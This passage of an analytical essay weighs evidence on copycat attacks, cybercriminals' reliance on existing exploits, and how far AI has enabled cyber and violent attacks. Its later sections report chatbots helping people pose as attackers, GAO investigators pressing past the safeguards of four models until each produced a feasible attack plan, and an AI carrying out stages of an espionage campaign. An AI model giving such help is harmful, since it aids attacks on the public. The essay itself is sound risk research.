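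Lankford and Tomek used the same data in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013* and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared how the real dates clustered with how 500 sets of random dates did and found no short-term contagion, although they acknowledged that longer-term copycat effects might exist.

Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) replied in *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* that Lankford and Tomek's test could hardly have detected contagion. The test counted the killings that came within 14 days of the previous one. Random dates would put 69 per cent of killings in that window, and the contagion model would put 71 per cent there. The figures are close because the contagion model's excess in the first week is largely cancelled by a deficit in the second. When Towers and colleagues compared the two models day by day, the contagion model fitted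 better. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but it does not rule out a shared cause, and they were defending their own result.

Later studies have not settled the matter. Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson found that the rate of American mass killings held steady across 323 cases from 2006 to 2016, according to the University of Illinois. Contagion could still have caused bursts around that steady average. Hornberger, King and Jacobson (2025) looked for contagion directly in *Temporal analysis of the clustering and hypothesized social contagion of mass killing* and found at most a subtle effect, according to Diouane and Silver (2026) in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*. Diouane and Silver also cite a 2021 study that found no short-term effect of media coverage on public mass shootings.

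At the other extreme, Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, estimated that each shooting prompts between 0.46 and 0.90 more, depending on which of four American datasets they used. At the highest estimate, nine in ten of the shootings in that dataset would be imitations. Their model could detect slower imitation because it did not assume that the effect fades in any particular way. But it did assume a constant background rate, so if shootings became more common for some other reason, it would count part of the increase as contagion. One of the datasets also includes gang shootings, where one attack may lead to another through revenge rather than imitation.

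Diouane and Silver asked the narrower question of whether an attacker's fate influences the next attacker's, using 200 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2024. Over about 20 days, each shooting whose perpetrator survived prompted an estimated 0.34 shootings in which the perpetrator died at the scene, though the plausible range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.80. They suggest that surviving attackers stay in the news longer because of investigations and trials.

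All these models are designed mainly to detect imitation within days or months, but the clearest copycats take longer. Diouane and Silver cite research on mass shooters who had a particular earlier killer as a role model. Nearly 80 per cent attacked more than a year after their role model, and the average gap was about eight years. Online communities that celebrate killers may help to keep such examples alive. A model based on a two-week effect would count nearly all of these copycats as independent attackers, so finding no short-term contagion does not rule out imitation.

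### Knowledge or attention?

Kingsley concluded from his examples that if attackers lack ideas, people who discuss possible attacks in public may supply them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of danger in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Among the forms he distinguished are data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea. The general idea may be all that a capable person needs.

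One objection is that the ideas in Kingsley's examples were public all along. Anyone who has seen a car accident knows that cars can kill. In the years after September 2001, journalists were asking why terrorists did not use simpler methods, but those discussions had no visible effect.

Bostrom describes a third form of information hazard, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to an idea adds to the risk even though the idea is already known. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for a promising one, and someone who points to a few of them shortens the search. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts at secrecy can backfire by suggesting to an adversary that the hidden idea is valuable. He classified these risks but did not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

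The best-known evidence is an al-Qaeda memo from April 1999, which the journalist Alan Cullison found on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to" chemical and biological weapons by repeatedly expressing concern about how simple they were to make. History books had described such weapons for decades, but Western warnings gave al-Qaeda a reason to think about them.

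Al-Qaeda then recruited people with scientific training and began work on a laboratory in Afghanistan, but it is not known to have produced a usable biological weapon. The warnings made the work sound easier than it was, so they may have led the group to waste its time. Drawing attention to a type of attack is most dangerous when the attack really is as easy as people say.

Holden's findings on hijackings suggest that publicity alone may not be enough to prompt copycat attacks. Failed hijackings also show the public that hijacking is possible, yet only successful ones led to further attempts. Would-be hijackers seem to have been waiting for evidence that it worked. The comparison is imperfect because failures may have received less coverage, but vehicle attacks followed a similar pattern. Written encouragement in 2010 had little visible effect, while the year with the most vehicle attacks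 in Western cities came after the deadly and heavily publicised attacks of 2016.

On this reading, a report of a successful attack is more dangerous than speculation about a possible one. It is also harder to withhold, because the public has good reasons to want to know about attacks that have happened.

### Bursts and quiet periods

If attackers imitate one another, attacks should come in bursts, and a quiet period is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a kind of attack happens once a year on average. If the attacks are independent, the chance of three years without one is only 5 per cent, so three quiet years would be good evidence that the danger had fallen. If each attack quickly prompts an average of 0.3 others, the same yearly average comes from fewer independent attacks, and the chance of three quiet years rises to about 12 per cent. If each prompts 0.9 others, the chance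 is about 74 per cent. Three quiet years would then be normal, even though the long-run average had not changed. This is one reason base rates, the past frequencies from which forecasters start, can mislead.

Short bursts of imitation cannot explain the whole increase in vehicle attacks. For quick imitation alone to multiply attacks by 20, each attack would have to prompt about 0.95 others on average, which is higher than any of the estimates for mass shootings. The increase has also lasted for more than a decade. It seems more likely that vehicle attacks became one of the methods attackers ordinarily consider, even without a recent example.

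The past rate of a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out successfully may therefore be a poor guide to how many would follow the first success. Vehicle attacks happened about once a year for half a century, and a forecaster relying on that record would have had no reason to expect 32 in Western cities in 2017.

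## Attackers settle for what already works: the evidence from cybercrime

Attackers may also leave an option unused because a familiar method already gives them what they want. Online crime is a better test of this than violence, because violent attackers are so few that most options would go unused anyway, while online crime has no such shortage. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, nearly 3,000 a day (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Yet most internet users ignore most security advice and come to no harm in a given year, and criminals never exploit the great majority of known software flaws.

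### Attacks that work but don't pay

Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley tried to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013). Security advice usually focuses on the weakest link, because an attacker needs only one way in, such as a bad password. Florêncio and Herley argued that this reasoning fails for someone who attacks a million people at once. That attacker has to pay for every attempt, including the failures, so the attack must make money on average.

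One of their examples is guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal learns the names of a million people's dogs. One in 100 of those people uses the name as a password, which gives the criminal access to 10,000 accounts. One in 100 of those accounts holds money the criminal can get out, $2,000 on average.

| | Each name costs $1 to find | Each name costs 10 cents to find |
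|---|---|---|
| People researched | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Accounts that yield money | 100 | 100 |
| Income | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of research | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | $800,000 loss | $100,000 profit |

The attack is unprofitable because the criminal cannot tell beforehand which 100 victims are worth attacking. Each of them brings in $2,000 and costs $1 to research, but researching everyone costs five times what those 100 bring in.

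The attack breaks even if each dog's name costs the attacker 20 cents. At 15 cents, it makes $50,000. If half of the people who used their dog's name then switched to better passwords, the attack would lose $50,000 at that same 15 cents, and the criminal would stop. The other half would be safe too, without changing anything. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence, because the attacker's profit depends on what all the users do together.

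Herley took the argument further in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, which deals only with people who attack for money. With about two billion internet users at the time, even two million attackers would have had 1,000 users each, so most people could never have received individual attention. Attackers can automate, which makes a million attempts cost little more than a thousand, but then everybody sees the attack and defenders respond. Attackers who don't automate have to work on each victim separately, and they need a cheap way to pick victims who will pay.

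Profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, he must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. A criminal with few past successes also has little evidence from which to learn such a sign.

Getting the money out is another obstacle. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley thought the supply of accomplices limited this kind of theft much more than the supply of stolen passwords did. He concluded that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

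All of this depends on human labour being expensive. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argued that language models could remove the protection this expense gives victims. Before language models, an attacker could put a lot of work into a few victims or very little into millions, but not both. A model that reads and writes cheaply could tailor an attack to each of a million victims, moving attackers from the left-hand column of the table to the right. The models' mistakes matter little, because if one attempt in ten fails, income falls by only a tenth. In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues found some of the attacks they studied too expensive to run widely, but they expected falling prices to change that.

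### The flaws that nobody uses

Researchers publish software flaws in a shared catalogue, and security companies record which ones attackers have exploited, meaning used against a real victim. Comparing the two is a way to count the flaws attackers have left unused.

By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited about 1 per cent of the security flaws published that year, according to VulnCheck (2026), which sells vulnerability data. The company also tracked exploit code for more than 10,000 of those flaws. Much of the AI-written code was useless or fake, but a lack of ready-made tools still does not explain why attackers left the other 99 per cent alone.

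*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), also from VulnCheck, has the latest figures. For each half-year, it compares the number of flaws newly known to have been exploited, whatever their age, with the number newly published. The ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Compared with the previous six months, the number of newly published flaws rose by 45 per cent, while the number newly known to have been exploited rose by only 10 per cent, to 495.

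These shares will grow somewhat, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, and some exploitation goes unnoticed. Older estimates also vary with the definition used. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites studies that put the exploited share at about 15 per cent and falling. Research on mass attacks against web users found that attackers relied on only about 100 of 50,000 flaws, or 0.2 per cent.

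Even among the flaws that attackers exploit, they use a few far more than the rest. Allodi reports that the most-used 10 per cent accounted for 90 per cent of the attacks on a million internet users. The number of exploited flaws is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks, because criminals can use one flaw millions of times.

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, offered an explanation for this concentration. Writing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, while attackers go on earning from the old one until enough owners have updated their machines. In the model, attackers put off writing another exploit as long as

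*C / R > δ / (λ + δ) × Δθ*

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, R is the most that attackers could earn if every machine were open to them, and Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open. λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ measures how strongly attackers prefer money now to money later. If λ and δ are equal, an exploit that opens another 2 per cent of machines is worth writing only if it costs less than 1 per cent of R. A second exploit for software that attackers can already break into opens no new machines, so it is never worth paying for.

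The researchers tested this on records from more than a million computers running products from Symantec, a security company. As the model predicted, mass attackers generally used one exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was a version of Internet Explorer, for which the second exploit was almost a copy of the first and so took almost no extra work. When a computer was attacked twice, 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent of the time both attacks used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of this work, estimated that attackers used an exploit for about two years before replacing it.

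The records end in 2013, and the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each attack hit. Attackers may also change tools faster now. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the small share of flaws exploited in his data suggests that most attackers still ignore most of them.

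### Claude Mythos and the supply of exploits

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* disputed a common expectation that attacks would grow as fast as the model's ability to find flaws.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argued that attackers choose the easiest way to get the result they want. Most can already get it with deceptive emails, stolen passwords and well-known flaws, so a new supply of exploits removes no obstacle for them. He also noted that convincing chatbots, cloned voices and deepfakes had become almost free and took no special skill to use, yet in his view they had produced far less fraud and misinformation than people had predicted. He believed that turning a new exploit into a working criminal operation is harder than using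 any of these tools. He thought forecasters should ask which groups of attackers had been waiting for new exploits and what they would do with them.

Garrity's figures mostly support Saxe's argument. He identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had reported from its own programme, 126 had become published flaws, and attackers had exploited one. But this is only a partial test, because Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected companies, so defenders had the better tool. Attackers may get more from similar models of their own.

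### The fivefold rise in losses

A reader replied to Saxe that the flood had in fact come. Losses reported to the FBI had risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, which the reader described as fairly consistent growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year.

The totals are right, but the growth was uneven. The FBI's figures rose by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, then by 21 to 33 per cent a year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the two fastest years, and more than a third of the whole increase, came before criminals could have made much use of it.

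The losses also don't track the number of attacks. Complaints rose by only 27 per cent over the five years, from about 792,000 to 1,009,000, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. If the average had stayed the same, the 2025 total would have been only about $5.3 billion. In 2024 complaints fell slightly while losses grew by a third, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025). AI could still be partly responsible, since a more convincing scam may take more from each victim.

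The FBI's report for 2025 lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 per cent of all reported losses. If AI caused all of these losses and none of them existed in 2020, they would account for about 5 per cent of the rise since that year. The true figure is probably higher because, as the FBI points out, many victims don't realise that a scammer used AI. But even if it were five times as high, AI would account for little more than a quarter of the rise, and some of those scams would have worked without it.

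Cryptocurrency is a better candidate. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half of the total. Victims who pay this way usually cannot reverse the payment, which removes the obstacle that Herley thought held back bank fraud. Victims lost $7.2 billion to fake cryptocurrency investments alone. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. Unpaid labour lets these groups give each target long personal attention, which is roughly the advantage that Carlini and colleagues expected from AI.

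The reader's reply counts against Saxe's general suggestion that little had changed, but much less against his main claim. Fraud made up about 85 per cent of the losses, and most fraud depends on deceiving a person, which doesn't require a new software exploit. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. That figure is certainly too low, because it leaves out lost business and many victims never report a loss.

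### Has AI increased the number of attacks?

Companies that run AI models can see some misuse directly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 observations of this activity and matched each to a technique in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They also scored each account from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed, and how much harm was done or could have been done.

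The share of accounts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Most users wanted help with preparations, and 69 per cent used the model to develop tools. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered, but these had some of the highest risk scores. A user's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, which suggests that the riskiest accounts did not all belong to experts.

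Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyberattacks. They cannot establish this from their data, because they studied only the banned accounts on which Anthropic had enough detail. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, and many of these users may never have completed an attack.

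Every one of the 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, but this is only limited evidence that AI users stick to familiar methods. The catalogue has no categories for an AI system that runs several stages of an attack by itself, which is the change Anthropic considers most important. In November 2025 the company disclosed an espionage campaign in which AI did this. The group behind it used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used at least as many, but the group received the maximum risk score because of how much the AI did unaided.

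Security companies' counts of attacks involving AI can also mislead, because they can rise when existing attackers adopt AI, even if nobody attacks more often. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* cites a CrowdStrike estimate that attacks by groups using AI rose by 89 per cent between 2024 and 2025. CSIS found that most of the attacks relied on existing methods and that AI made them faster and cheaper. It expected the largest gains to go to moderately skilled groups, which know enough to correct a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff for large operations.

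The evidence for a real increase became stronger in the second half of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving AI agents, and the centre said AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while reducing their costs. But it also said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

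A public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), shows a similar increase. It lists 27 reported attacks involving AI in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The number in which the AI itself carried out part of the attack rose from none in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026. The tracker counts published reports, so some of the growth comes from journalists and companies paying more attention.

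In early December, Reuters reported that some companies that help victims recover were turning victims away because of a surge in incidents, according to *AIによるサイバー攻撃急増受け、被害者からの支援要請断るセキュリティ企業も* (佐々山, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. This is a sign that the total number of serious attacks has risen, because more attention alone would not overwhelm these companies. Nobody has published a reliable count of all attacks, with and without AI, so we don't know how large the rise is.

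Saxe looks right about the kind of attack but too relaxed about the number. Attackers have kept to openings they already knew about, as he expected, because a shortage of exploits never held most of them back. But AI also reduces the labour each attack takes, and according to Florêncio and Herley, that labour was a large part of what limited attackers. With less labour per attack, criminals can attack more people through the same openings.

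### From profit to mass violence

Cybercrime has plenty of willing attackers, but they leave about 99 per cent of new flaws alone because the other 1 per cent is enough for them. A long list of untried ways to kill people is therefore weak evidence that hardly anybody wants to. A better reason to think such people are scarce is that even the simplest and most familiar attacks are rare.

Criminals' reason for leaving openings unused applies less well to catastrophic attacks. Herley's condition applies to people who need their income to exceed their costs over many attempts. An attacker who wants to kill many people once, and expects to die or go to prison, has no later attempts to pay for. Such a person may spend years and all their savings on a plan that a profit-seeking criminal would not consider.

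NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack on record, was not an ordinary crime for profit either. Western governments attributed it to the Russian military. It did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, roughly as much as all the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2022. Even very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI told Transformer (*AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped — for now at least*).

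Violent attackers also have limited time and patience. The work-averse model does not require attackers to want money, and Allodi and colleagues mention admiration on hacker forums as another possible reward. Someone who wants notoriety or revenge can also settle for a familiar method that seems good enough, which is consistent with the fact that most lone actors choose simple weapons. Terrorists have switched methods when security measures blocked the old one, much as cybercriminals replace an exploit when it stops working.

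Cheaper tools should still affect the number of violent attacks less than the number of online attacks. An online criminal can make thousands of attempts, learn from each and face little risk of arrest, so lower labour costs quickly lead to more attacks. The main barriers to committing a massacre are having to kill people and having to give up one's own life or freedom, and AI lowers neither.

How readily attackers settle for existing methods also depends on their ambition. A gunman who wants to kill people he hates already has a method that works, but a group that wants to kill many thousands has no familiar one. It therefore has a reason to experiment and to keep going after failures, as Aum Shinrikyo did for five years. The habit of using what already works plausibly explains why most attackers don't innovate, but it offers little protection against the few whose aims no existing method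 can meet.

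## What attackers have done with AI so far

AI has probably increased the number of serious cyberattacks, mostly through weaknesses that attackers already knew about. It could also have led to more acts of mass violence, made them deadlier, or done neither, if attackers now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine. Several organisations count attacks that involved AI, but that count would rise in all three cases.

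### The recorded cases

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), a press release from a London non-profit that counters terrorists' use of the internet, reports more than 30 public cases by July 2026 in which terrorists, other violent extremists or people involved in mass violence had used AI as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The count therefore excludes propaganda made with AI but includes attacks with no political motive.

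The 70 deaths occurred in attacks where somebody had used AI at some stage, but AI didn't necessarily cause them. One such attack was the explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least 13 people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack. We can't tell from this how many people would have died if the group had used other sources.

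A narrower study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots helped with preparations (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). ICCT had identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the "potential planning". They have not said what the AI contributed.

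ICCT's twelve cases are a small share of all plots. Europol and ISD together counted 119 attacks and plots in the European Union and the United States in 2025. At that pace there would have been about 220 by the time ICCT published its analysis, so its twelve cases are roughly one in twenty, and adding Britain and Canada would lower the share further. A much larger share of young people in these countries use chatbots, so either attackers seldom ask chatbots for help or most of those who do are missing from the collection.

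Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, reported a notable rise that year in cases of AI use in their own database of plots and attacks. Attackers used AI to learn, produce images of the attack they had in mind, and refine their plans in conversation. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which cites their work, notes that there is still little evidence that AI improved the results of attacks.

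In some cases AI plainly contributed little. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) mentions a 16-year-old who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025, and the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California, who had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities. Neither a manifesto nor a picture makes an attack easier to carry out. In other cases the controversy is about a company's failure to report a user. For example, British Columbia plans to sue OpenAI over violent messages by the attacker in the February 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting.

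### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Two American bombings in 2025 are among the best-known cases. On 1 January, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. He had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and tactics, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* (2026).

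The Las Vegas sheriff said this was the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI replied that its chatbot had only given already public information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal acts. ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some searching, but he had long military experience, enough money and a willingness to die. In his notes he called the explosion "a wake up call" and denied that it was terrorism, so he seems to have wanted an audience more than a high death toll. He would probably have carried out much the same attack without AI.

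The second case is the bombing of the fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May. Federal prosecutors said the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, had asked an AI chat application about explosives. They also charged Daniel Park with sending Bartkus a large quantity of explosive material. They said Park had stayed at Bartkus's home for about two weeks early in the year, and that the two men had experimented together in the garage. Park died in custody before trial.

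If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus got materials, company and practice from another person, not from AI. His attack would probably also have happened without AI, though this is less clear than in the Las Vegas case because he had no comparable training. A chatbot's answers could have made his bomb more powerful or given him the confidence to continue, but the public record is inconclusive on both.

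### Why "AI was used" does not mean "AI caused it"

More than a billion people use chatbots, so some attackers will have used one even if AI has no effect on violence. Police often find maps and internet searches on attackers' phones, and they will find chat records in more investigations as people come to use chatbots for ordinary questions.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a country has 100 attacks a year and a tenth of the attackers use a chatbot to prepare. A few years later, 60 per cent do. The table compares what happens if AI has no effect with what happens if it causes ten extra attacks.

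| | Earlier year | Later year, no effect | Later year, ten extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Attacks involving AI | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Attacks caused by AI | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A tracker of AI cases would show a sixfold rise in one situation and a sevenfold rise in the other, so its readers could not tell which situation their country was in. Of the 70 cases in the last column, 60 would have happened anyway.

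A better test is to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack, as Schuurman and Carthy did for access to weapons. If 60 per cent of both groups had asked chatbots about weapons, asking would not help distinguish attackers from the rest. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because people may decide to attack before they ask a chatbot, just as they may decide before they get a weapon.

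We also need to know what attackers would have used without AI. Before chatbots, some lone actors downloaded training manuals and others got advice from people. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that planners in conflict zones used to encourage lone actors over social media, and that some lone actors now turn to ChatGPT for that support. Dass expects more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI will lead to many more attacks or make them more successful.

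Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information, but he worries more about chatbots' speed and their ability to coach users. His argument is about people who would have given up without a chatbot, and a collection of attacks and plots cannot show how many such people there were.

The total number of attacks avoids some of these problems. START's American count rose by 41 per cent in 2025, but Europol's count for the European Union fell by 22 per cent. Chatbots spread in both places, so AI was evidently not the main cause of both trends. But if AI had caused one American attack in 20, or about 17 of the 332 START counted, nobody could have detected it from the total. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 18 in either direction even if attacks were independent of one another, and politics and imitation move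 it much further.

### An armed group with its own AI teams

The strongest evidence that AI has made attacks more effective comes from a war involving the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026, as she recounts in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Her study, published in July 2026, draws on 57 interviews with 27 people from two rival factions, including Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

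HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had set up special units to question AI systems and pass the answers to commanders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access. Operatives linked to Islamic State had trained selected commanders, with about 30 to 50 people at one session. The factions used AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons, protect their security and review what had gone wrong. One commander said, "God has helped us, and so will AI," and many of the former members were enthusiastic.

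This contradicts the common view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI for anything except propaganda. Special units also let an organisation keep a skill when a member leaves. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the units have between five and 20 people. Few lone actors could assign even one person to put questions to an AI.

The former members said AI had given them more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, and HSToday says she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from her report, that several improvements together enabled complex operations that no single one could have. Former fighters can describe what changed after they began using AI, but they cannot easily separate its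 effects from those of new equipment, foreign trainers and their own experience.

Attackers who get advice from AI may still lack the skill to carry it out. ISWAP used AI to work out how its fighters could copy a motorcycle stunt from a film. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight managed the jump. A group with thousands of fighters could absorb such losses, but a lone actor who made a fatal mistake could not try again.

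Boko Haram's aims remained conventional, although some members told Juelich that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. She treats this as a warning about chemical and biological attacks, but the members described an interest rather than a programme like Aum Shinrikyo's. The group may have stayed with guns and bombs because it found them good enough, because it lacked the skill to use other weapons, or because the AI systems of the time could not help enough.

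The 27 people interviewed are not a random sample, and they may have exaggerated or misremembered, though agreement between rival factions makes the general account more credible. Most of the AI use they described dates from 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved since. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s and was deadly for years before ChatGPT existed. If the former members are right, AI has made some of the group's attacks more harmful, but their accounts do not establish that the group has attacked more often.

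### What chatbots will provide

Researchers have also tested chatbots by posing as attackers. The largest such test is the Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism published with its count of cases. For this benchmark, researchers put almost 2,500 single questions, based on terrorists' real uses of AI, to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave usable help that a web search would not easily find, and 57 per cent were full refusals.

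The one-third figure is the average share of requests that models helped with, though some accounts misreport it as the share of models that helped. Most models helped with some requests and refused others, so a user who met one refusal might have got an answer to the next question. The average includes two models with their safety controls removed, so it is probably somewhat lower for models as companies release them. But the test used only single questions in English, and a persistent user might get further.

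The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN reported a higher rate in March 2026. In December 2025, their researchers tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12 per cent of cases, according to the Irish Examiner. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses.

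The two rates measure different things. CCDH and CNN counted any assistance, including information about places and weapons that a map or a shop could provide, while the benchmark measured whether an answer improved on a web search. OpenAI called the CCDH methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said the researchers had tested an older model. Google's objection is reasonable, but many chatbots answered users who presented themselves as violent children, which is still evidence of weak safeguards at the time.

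In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether a determined team could get a complete plan from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. All four eventually produced plans, each in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged them feasible after research, surveillance and interviews with experts (*Artificial Intelligence*, November 2026).

GAO's four-out-of-four result doesn't measure how often ordinary users would succeed, because its investigators kept going after each system's safeguards had stopped them, knew how to check the answers, and faced no risk of a suspended account or a report to the police. GAO says that the information "wasn't new", but that the systems assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That would greatly help someone who finds planning tedious, although GAO did not test the difference by having a second team prepare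 the same plans without AI.

None of these tests measures uplift, because none compares people who have AI with people who don't. They also end when the model answers, before any practical work begins.

An older test suggests that how often chatbots help with harmful requests may not have changed much. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, researchers who ran 2,250 trials on five platforms got relevant answers to 30 per cent of their questions about planning attacks. That is close to the one-third in the benchmark, though the questions and standards differed. If chatbots have been giving such answers for several years, refusals alone are less likely to explain why there are so few known cases.

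### Novices in the laboratory

Uplift is easier to measure in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use AI. Most such work concerns biology.

The first studies tested only what people could write down. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews four of them. One, from 2023, suggested that chatbots could help students plan a biological attack, but it had no comparison group. The think tank RAND then split 45 participants into teams with internet access and teams that also had AI, and found no significant difference between their plans. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found no significant gain from using GPT-4. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail to judge the result.

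Later models did much better on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer. Those with AI got more than 17 per cent right, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. The study's figure of 4.16 times the accuracy is a ratio of odds; the share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high. On some tests the novices with AI came close to or beat human experts.

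Results were different in a physical laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the skills needed to make a virus, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff judged the results without knowing which group had produced them.

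| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Experts' forecast for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

AI made no visible difference to the main result, and forecasters had greatly overestimated how well both groups would do. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, though even that could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored.

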